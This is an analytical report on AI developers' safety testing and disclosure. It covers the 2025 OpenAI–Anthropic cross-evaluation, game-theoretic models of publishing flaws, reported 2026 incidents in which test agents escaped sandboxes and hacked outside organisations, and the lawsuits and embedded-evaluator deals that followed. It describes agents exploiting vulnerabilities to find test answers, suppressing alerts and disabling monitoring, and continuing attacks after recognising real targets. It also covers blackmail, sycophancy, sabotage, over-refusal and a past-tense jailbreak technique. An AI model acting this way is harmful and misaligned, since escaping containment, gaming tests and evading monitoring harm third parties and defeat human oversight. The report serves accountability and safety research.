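In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. Because both companies' flaws became public at the same time, neither had to face the publicity while the other appeared to have no flaws. American government testing protects developers differently, by keeping their flaws private.

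### How the exercise worked

The companies did the testing in June and early July. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in text before they answer. OpenAI's companion report (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also included results for its own models.

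Each company tested the other's released models through the public API. To allow this, each relaxed some of the filters outside its own models that would have blocked the test questions. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and users of ChatGPT or the Claude app might have had further protections.

Each company chose from the tests it already used in-house. Anthropic mostly put OpenAI's models into long simulated situations to see what harmful things they were inclined to do. OpenAI checked whether Claude obeyed its instructions under pressure, resisted jailbreaks, stated falsehoods as fact or deceived its supervisors.

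The exercise covered only released models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, too late for Anthropic to test it. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with Anthropic's tools. Anthropic skipped tests that needed a model's private reasoning text.

Each company published its own report on the other's models. They shared their results with each other first, which Anthropic said was to avoid major misunderstandings. Neither report mentions a right for the tested company to block findings. The tested company therefore had less control over disclosure than OpenAI had when CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI disclosed those flaws itself.

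### What OpenAI found in Claude

OpenAI's most striking result came from testing whether models hallucinate, or make up facts. It asked short factual questions with web browsing turned off, and the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of them. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both declined about a third of history questions, but Opus 4 declined 62% of music questions and Sonnet 4 declined 81%. When they did answer a music question, Opus 4 was right half the time and Sonnet 4 a quarter of the time.

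OpenAI's reasoning models had the opposite weakness. In a separate test with questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made up more answers. A customer could reasonably prefer either, depending on whether a wrong answer is worse for them than no answer.

To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. Putting the request in the past tense worked best against Claude, for example by asking how people used to promote racism. But OpenAI's staff reviewed many of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated grader, which had marked some of Claude's politer refusals as failures.

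Both Claude models got a perfect score on a test of keeping a password secret, as did OpenAI's o3. OpenAI also ran 13 simulated tasks that tempted a model to break a promise or lie about its work, repeating each task for a total of 100 runs. It found almost no difference overall between the two companies' models.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Bowman and colleagues used a version of Claude to play the user in thousands of simulated conversations, and another copy of Claude to score the replies. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests when their instructions encouraged it. They helped simulated users shop for nuclear materials on the dark web, make improvised bombs and plan attacks on sporting events. Some requests took several attempts or a flimsy excuse, but most needed only a direct request. Opus 4 did many of the same things, though it resisted more,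 and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, was a problem to some degree in every model except o3. In the worst cases, a model encouraged a user who seemed to be having delusions. The model usually pushed back at first and suggested getting help, then gave in after a few more messages. This was especially common in GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Opus 4. Even o3 had lapses, such as going along with a simulated cancer patient who believed an oncologist was poisoning them.

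o3's caution also led it to refuse harmless requests in about 4% of these deliberately extreme conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In a fictional scenario that gave models a chance to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two models, so their figures can't be compared with those for other models.

Anthropic's report also included unfavorable findings about its own models. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well behaved as Claude overall. Opus 4 was the model most likely to leak information to outsiders after finding what looked like serious wrongdoing. Claude models were also better at secretly sabotaging a task, although Anthropic attributed most of that difference to test software that handicapped OpenAI's models.

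### The effect of publishing together

The assurance version of the worked model shows what the companies gained by coordinating. In that version, Alder loses by testing alone, so it volunteers only if it thinks Birch is more likely than not to do the same. An agreement to publish on the same day removes the outcome in which only Alder is exposed. Alder then gets 3 if both test and 0 if neither does, and no longer has to guess what Birch will do.

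Birch might still back out at the last moment. It would lose by doing so in the assurance game, getting 2 instead of 3, but would gain in the original prisoner's dilemma, where joint testing gives it only 1. Testing each other gives the companies some protection even then, because once the tests are finished, Alder has Birch's results and can publish them if Birch breaks the agreement.

A developer whose model comes out worse still loses when the two publish together. Suppose Alder thinks Birch's model has a serious flaw with probability 1/2 and its own has one with probability q. Alder gains 6 if only Birch's model is flawed and loses 6 if only its own is, so it expects a transfer of 3 − 6q. Testing itself is worth 1, which makes the exchange worth 4 − 6q, and Alder would refuse if q were above 2/3. With the extra reward of 2 for joint testing, the exchange is worth 6 − 6q, and Alder would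 agree unless it was certain its own model was flawed. Such exchanges should therefore appeal most to developers that expect to do about as well as their partner, and least to those that think their own models are very likely to have serious flaws.

The 2025 tests found flaws in both companies' models, and news coverage treated the companies alike. The heise online article *Jailbreak or drug lab?* named both in its headline and warned that the two reports were not directly comparable. A year later, when AISI published unflattering findings about Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at least one headline named only Anthropic.

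The companies also had less at stake than in the worked model. By the time the reports appeared, GPT-5 had been out for several weeks, and OpenAI wrote that it was substantially better on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse. Anthropic also had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, and reported significant progress on misuse. Both companies could therefore present the published flaws as problems they were already fixing. Evaluating an unreleased model would have tested their willingness more, because a bad result might have delayed a launch.

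If Alder and Birch are the only companies in the market and testing finds flaws in both their models, neither loses business to the other. But if a third company, Cedar, sells a similar model and has stayed out of the testing, Alder and Birch could each lose business worth 6 to Cedar, which would turn a payoff of 3 into −3. Google, Meta and xAI were in Cedar's position in August 2025, as neither report covered their models.

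OpenAI or Anthropic could have tested a rival's models without its agreement, because anyone can pay to use a released model. Anthropic had already published a separate study that tested whether OpenAI's models would resort to blackmail. But testing is harder when the rival won't relax its filters, and readers have more reason to suspect the tester's motives when the rival hasn't agreed to it.

### Rivals as judges

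A competitor has a reason to make its rival look bad, but it also has some advantages as a tester. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power between developers and outside evaluators, who also face potential conflicts of interest. OpenAI, by contrast, does not depend on Anthropic's goodwill to stay in business, and it knows from its own models where to look for problems.

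The two reports contain little sign of sabotage. Most of the known distortions came from tools that each company had built for itself, and not all of them favoured the tester. Bowman and colleagues ran most of their tests with software designed for Claude, which caused GPT-4o and o3 to make clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. The copy of Claude that scored the replies usually did so without information about which model had written them, but it may still have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own. OpenAI had built many of its tests around weaknesses it had found in its own models, which probably made Claude look better.

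Leniency is harder to rule out. Each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, and each saw the other's results in advance, so both could gain by being lenient. Neither report reads like a whitewash. Anthropic, for example, described GPT-4.1 giving detailed help with a biological weapon. But each company chose which tests to run, and an outsider can't know what it left out. An independent evaluator running the same tests on both companies' models would have removed much of this doubt.

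### A second agreement that stalled

The companies differed over how much of this work they wanted to do. In an interview with TechCrunch, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called on AI companies to test their rivals' models (Zeff 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). At Anthropic, Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of the company's testing, because they took a lot of organising and required experience with unfamiliar models. They thought Anthropic could reach more developers by releasing its test materials for anyone to use, which it had begun to do. Neither report mentions an invitation to a particular third company.

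In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had discussed a more formal arrangement. A Chinese-language summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, dates the talks to earlier that year and gives the main terms. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

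Accounts of what happened next conflict. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* said the companies were still negotiating. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that they had reached the contract stage, then dropped the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan was writing for an investment site and took this from another outlet, so it is weak evidence, but it fits The Information's word "neared" better than Mint's version does. No signed agreement has become public since. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI later opened its internal systems to four outside evaluators, none of which was a rival developer.

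Ehsan suggests several reasons why the companies' lawyers might have objected. A rival that probes a model learns where its defences fail. It could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. The promise not to keep data looks like an attempt to prevent distillation, though it might also have left a tester without the evidence to defend a disputed finding. These worries are real, but they also existed in 2025 and did not stop the first exercise.

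Legal liability may be a more serious obstacle. Elon Musk, who had floated a similar scheme, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous" if a company released a model after a rival had warned it of a danger. That would give the company a strong reason to heed a warning, but also a reason to avoid receiving one. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing almost certainly cannot stay voluntary, because companies that take part create a written record of known risks and those that stay out do not. This conclusion is too strong, since nobody has explained why the deal failed, but simultaneous publication does leave the legal problem unsolved. It equalises the two partners' reputations and leaves both with a legal risk that Cedar avoids.

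### Competition law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, such as agreements to fix prices or limit supply. Testing each other's released models and publishing the results seems very different from such agreements, since customers get more information and neither company agrees to sell less. The legal risk would grow if the companies privately shared details of unreleased models, which could reveal their commercial plans, or agreed to hold back any model that failed a rival's test. Agreeing to hold back models would be the most useful of these steps for safety, but it is also the closest to an agreement to limit supply.

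In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. As Claims Journal describes it, the exemption covers sharing information, so an agreement to delay a release would still carry some legal risk. A person familiar with the proposal said it had become part of an annual defence bill, but the chances of Congress passing any AI proposal that year were slim.

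Critics worry more about what large developers might do to smaller ones. Ehsan warns that two dominant companies certifying each other could make it harder for others to enter the market while doing little to make models safer. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, has described the big developers' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors through compliance costs, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. He was talking about regulation, though, and the 2025 exercise imposed no costs on anyone else. The objection applies better to a safety standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch by early 2027 without government oversight, as reported in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Adding a third large developer would leave fewer companies able to profit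 by staying out, but if customers came to expect the body's approval, smaller developers would have to meet standards written by their largest competitors.

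## The unauthorized intrusions of 2026 and who disclosed them

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission while their developers were training or testing them. Most were being tested for hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards switched off. A victim announced one attack, journalists uncovered others, and developers reported some themselves. The incidents therefore show how developers handle bad news when they have some say over whether it becomes public, and what happens to those developers afterwards.

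| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an unidentified AI agent had broken into its systems. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. |
| 30 July | Anthropic announced that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, starting in April. |
| 5 August | The Information reported that a Meta model had hacked another company, and Meta confirmed the incident. |
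| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and two outside research groups published their own. |
| September | Anthropic disclosed a fourth case. |
| September | News outlets reported that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on an Australian government site in June. |
| September | Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. |
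| 16 November | California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. |

### Hugging Face speaks first

Hugging Face detected the first of these intrusions itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by an autonomous AI system that reached some internal datasets and credentials. When it published the disclosure, the company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model had carried it out or who was running it.

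The attackers were OpenAI's agents, which had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a hacking test. OpenAI took several days to realise this. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August. On 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July OpenAI found agents attacking its own network. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

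In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That seems to have been true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the announcement left out that the connection to Hugging Face came from talking to the victim.

OpenAI went public quickly, the day after it made the connection, but by then it had little to gain from silence. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) had already covered the attack as one of the first documented cases of its kind. Hugging Face was still investigating, and OpenAI's request about the credentials had given it a strong clue. If OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face could probably have named OpenAI within days. Hugging Face therefore forced the basic disclosure, though OpenAI chose to make it quickly.

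Hugging Face could also check what OpenAI said. In late July it published its own technical account, which supported OpenAI's claim that the models were looking for test answers, according to Fortune (2026). A developer that discloses an intrusion has less control over how it is described when the victim is well informed.

OpenAI had more choice about its later disclosures. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it admitted that as early as late May an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious this was. Hugging Face could not have known any of it. The admission was also awkward because in July OpenAI had described the test environment as "highly isolated".

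### One testing firm, three developers

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at three organisations. One model reached a database of a company's live records. Another released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and a third broke into a company's application.

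All of these runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Anthropic found the three incidents on 24 July, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could have repaired its test environments, told the victims in private and hoped that nobody would talk. Its account is the clearest voluntary disclosure of the year, although Anthropic was under some pressure to publish. OpenAI's news had made it likely that journalists would ask other developers about similar incidents, and by 27 July people at several other organisations knew about Anthropic's.

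Disclosing second also gave Anthropic an advantage, because it could compare its incidents with OpenAI's, whereas OpenAI had no rival's incident to compare with its own. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing, then wrote that its own models had reached the internet through an open path, while OpenAI's had escaped by exploiting an unknown vulnerability. It regarded its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the match between a model's behaviour and what its developer intends. The comparison is largely fair, but it flatters Anthropic, because in all four runs that affected one of the companies, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised at some point that the target was real and carried on. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a note to clients from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, described the second disclosure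 as a helpful comparison.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of unauthorised access, as Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported.

Meta's incident became public when The Information reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company's systems and changed them. The model had reached the internet because of an error in a test environment that Meta had worked on with Irregular. Meta then confirmed that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. According to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the company promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts, but NPR (2026) could not get more details from the company about what the model had done.

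NPR pointed out that Meta's statement came on the day Mark Zuckerberg announced a preview of Muse Code, a new coding agent. The Information's story probably determined the statement's timing, though the overlap could look like an attempt to bury the news. Meta may also have been preparing its own announcement when the story appeared.

Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. In Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), an Irregular spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Anthropic, by contrast, had written that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

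Google's incident took longer to emerge. Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular, and Google confirmed this in September, according to a press report quoted by Willison (2026). The confirmation came about four months after the break-ins and more than a month after Anthropic had named Irregular and urged other developers to search their records. It isn't publicly known when Google or Meta first knew. If Google found the incidents only in September, its silence over the summer reflects poor monitoring rather than concealment.

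These cases give a distorted picture of how often developers manage to keep break-ins secret. Meta's and Google's incidents are known because reporters found out about them. A developer that managed to keep a break-in secret would not appear among these cases, and neither would one that never searched for break-ins.

### An Australian health site and a longer list

In June an OpenAI agent bypassed controls on an Australian government site for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It reached non-public files, but there was no sign that it obtained patient records, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). The public learned of this about three months later.

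OpenAI had meanwhile published an update on 28 July on its review's findings so far. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, it listed a few cases where OpenAI's models had used exposed credentials to get into accounts on other services. The review had found nothing else of comparable severity or scale. The update did not mention the Australian site. OpenAI may not have discovered that intrusion yet, or may have thought it too minor to list. A customer who read the update would not have learned that one of the company's agents had entered a government system.

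The longest list became public through a lawsuit in which California alleges that OpenAI told the state attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Some may involve agents that never left OpenAI's own network, so the figure doesn't necessarily contradict the July update.

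OpenAI supplied the figure to an office that was looking into its conduct, and the public heard it from the attorney general. This makes it weaker evidence of the company's openness than if OpenAI had published it. It is also unclear whether OpenAI offered the number during its briefings or gave it in response to a subpoena.

### Searches, repairs and an outside report

Within days, OpenAI's announcement prompted a review by Anthropic, which led two organisations to learn of break-ins they had missed. OpenAI bore most of the embarrassment, while Anthropic, a competitor, used the lesson to find problems of its own. This resembles the free riding on safety knowledge described earlier, except that Anthropic then added to that shared knowledge by publishing its findings. Its post gave Irregular's other customers a specific reason to check their own tests. It is not known whether Meta or Google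 found their incidents that way.

Users of other software benefited too. OpenAI's agents had exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely sold package-management tool, and OpenAI reported these to the tool's maker. It could have done that confidentially, as security researchers often do, so the repair didn't depend on publicity as Anthropic's search did.

OpenAI also changed its testing. Before the attack, it had monitored the written reasoning of many of its models in training but not in the tests that led to the intrusion. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during an evaluation or during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. After the most severe alerts,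 staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This account comes from OpenAI, and outsiders have had limited opportunity to check it.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, carried out the main outside check. Their analysis of the attack was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's technical report. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

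That week included the attack on Hugging Face and the agents' preparations for it. But by OpenAI's timeline, agents left their first message on the unauthorised board on 12 May and gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster on 19 July. The outside analysis therefore covered one week out of about ten. The events that reflect worst on OpenAI's management, including the warnings it missed in May, fell outside that week. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on OpenAI's own document to report those failures. OpenAI deserves credit for admitting them, but readers must rely on the company to know how complete the admission is.

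Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a broader review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts. Both companies later went further and let outside evaluators work inside them.

### Inquiries and lawsuits

Meta waited for a journalist to break the news, but it still drew official attention. On 7 August, two days after Meta's confirmation, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg. She appreciated that Meta had shared its preliminary findings, but asked about what it had not shared, including when it had detected the intrusion, when it had told the victim, and whether it had informed any federal agency. She also asked whether any Meta model had broken out before and, if so, why the company had not disclosed it. She requested answers by 7 September and called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure.

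The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). Such investigations can take years. This one covers companies that disclosed early, late or not at all, so it disadvantages early disclosers only if investigators rely mainly on what companies have already published.

OpenAI has faced more than its competitors. A public-interest law group sued it over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September, according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The group argued that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do. Fifteen states besides California have demanded that the company preserve its records of the incident. (At least eight states have also sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, but those cases have nothing to do with the intrusions.)

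California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation of OpenAI by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. His office served a subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November. The state claims OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other people's systems. It also claims the company's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

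Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two companies named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could instead count violations by, for instance, the number of misleading statements or people misled. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI trains and tests models would probably matter more, because it could slow the company but not its competitors.

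The dispute about openness is central to the case. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state claims OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information," along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times.

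OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said the suit appeared to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He cited OpenAI's technical report, the independent report it had commissioned and its notices to affected organisations. By mid-November no court had ruled on any of the state's claims.

California's objection that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from its models during experiments could affect testing more widely, because evaluators such as AISI need such versions to measure what a model can do. The suit seems aimed at tests that combine weakened safeguards with poor containment, and a well-isolated test would presumably be easier to defend. Until a court rules on that distinction, a cautious developer might run fewer tests of this kind or withhold these versions from outside evaluators.

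### Was OpenAI punished for its candour?

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out comes close to a claim that it was penalized for being open. There is some evidence for this, since much of the state's case draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. The figure of 80 came from the company, and the allegation that it ignored signs of escaping agents before the attack matches its admission in August. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research, published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude from this that it is better to publish less.

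But OpenAI's incident was also the worst of those known. California alleges that about 700 agents took part in an attack that lasted two and a half days. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through new vulnerabilities they had found, gained extensive control of another company's systems and then took over part of OpenAI's own network. Anthropic's models used basic methods in six runs and got out through a connection that nobody had closed. An attorney general choosing one company to sue could have picked OpenAI solely because its incident was the most severe.

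Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is the best available way to test whether prosecutors punish candour. Anthropic's disclosure was more voluntary, since no victim had come forward, yet California has sued only OpenAI. Location doesn't explain the difference, because Anthropic, Google and Meta are also based in the state. If prosecutors were punishing candour, Anthropic would have been an obvious target, because it had published the number of runs it searched, described each break-in and admitted that a model had continued after recognising that its target was real.

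In 2025 Bonta had approved OpenAI's restructuring on the basis of a binding agreement that included security commitments, so he could also accuse the company of breaking those commitments, whatever it published later. He has said that he is also watching whether the rest of the industry complies with state law.

The order of events weakens the claim further, because Hugging Face went public first. If OpenAI had stayed silent, it would still have faced an angry victim and a likely investigation, and it would have looked worse when its role emerged. Silence might have kept the evidence about May, and perhaps the October and November research, from coming out, but it would not have prevented the lawsuit. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta attributes the attack to a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He could have made that argument from the attack alone,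 though less persuasively.

So far these are legal costs, and there is much less evidence that OpenAI lost customers. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov in August that trust in frontier models had eroded and that security was becoming more important when companies chose technology partners. He predicted that this would cause business problems for the developers, but he was speaking about frontier developers in general rather than OpenAI in particular. No public sales figures isolate the effect of the incident, and OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September would make any effect hard to find.

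OpenAI's customers had some reason to stay because, according to OpenAI, the attack did not affect their data or the products they used, so it mostly harmed third parties. Customers who wanted to leave also had fewer rivals without a known intrusion to choose from as the summer went on. OpenAI was the only developer with a known intrusion for nine days, until Anthropic's announcement. Meta's intrusion became known six days after that, and Google's in September. In the worked model, business moves only to a rival with no published flaw, so each new disclosure should have reduced OpenAI's losses.

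Delays did OpenAI more commercial harm. It paused some training, still had its largest planned training run on hold when it published its August report, and said its research had suffered significantly. It would have needed most of the repairs even if nobody had heard about the attack, because its test environment was unsafe, though publicity may have made it harder to cut them short.

### The price of speaking late

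Anthropic's decision to publish its own flaw looks odd under the worked model. It gave up the business worth 6 that Anthropic stood to gain when only OpenAI had a published flaw.

The risk of a leak can change this. Let p be the chance that the news comes out anyway, and C the extra loss a developer then suffers for having kept quiet. Silence is worth 6(1 − p) − pC and publishing is worth 0, so publishing is better once p exceeds 6/(6 + C). That threshold is one in three if C is 12, and two in three if C is 3. Anthropic had to notify three victims and a testing firm, so it had good reason to think p was high. It may also have published because it thought other developers needed the warning, a motive the model doesn't include.

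The cases of Meta and Google give some idea of C. Meta received hostile questions and a letter from a senator, but there is little sign so far that either company suffered more than Anthropic, which had come forward voluntarily. If that remains true, C is low, and a developer that discovers a break-in no victim has noticed will often do better to keep quiet.

California's lawsuit could encourage or discourage disclosure. A judgment that OpenAI misled the public and withheld incidents would raise C for every developer. A judgment that rested mainly on OpenAI's own reports would make publishing more expensive, unless the law protected companies that report their own incidents. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the case might also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other. The public would probably not get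 that account if OpenAI settled before trial.

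## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A developer that discovers an embarrassing flaw may do better to keep quiet, as the leak calculation suggests. That is much harder if outsiders work in its offices, see what its own staff see, and can publish what they find. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let in outsiders of this kind, known as embedded evaluators. Both companies had made agreements by mid-November, but on quite different terms.

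Ordinary outside testing measures what a model does when given a task. OpenAI has supported such testing on early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 outside groups examined deception, laboratory planning and hacking, among other things. Evaluators embedded in the company can also study how training shaped the model, what it has done in the company's own work, and what its developers knew.

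### From a promise to a contract

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They would also have the right to publish without the developer's approval. Amodei wanted them to report key findings "without editorial control", according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged the same day that his company would match Anthropic. A few days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

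On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page Accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but it does not specify how evaluators should carry this out. A company could therefore comply with the Accord without letting outside evaluators work in its offices or giving them the right to publish their findings.

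That month, evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, and argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer.

In private talks, the companies offered evaluators less than they had promised publicly. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control. The companies worried that a report could reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators' staff could take them to a rival. One of the two people said negotiators had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's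 position in talks with some evaluators had softened.

Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. These replies don't refute much of the account, since Anthropic acknowledged wanting approval rights in some cases. Reuters had also seen a contract between a developer and an evaluator that could bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without consent.

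### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms for evaluators on 15 October. A Reuters report carried by NDTV describes the three levels of access the company is setting up. Evaluators at the first level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly. Evaluators at the third level have similar publication rights and also get access like an employee's.

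METR was the only evaluator at the third level when Anthropic made the announcement. Six of its staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

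Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the material itself.

The exclusion of architecture could matter because evaluators rely heavily on models' chains of thought, and a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information a developer considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. Anthropic's terms let METR complain about missing architectural information but don't give METR access to it.

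Anthropic had already tried a milder version of this arrangement. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. METR saw the unredacted report and publicly assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. By October, the company had some experience of an outsider judging what it withheld, which probably made the stronger promise easier to keep.

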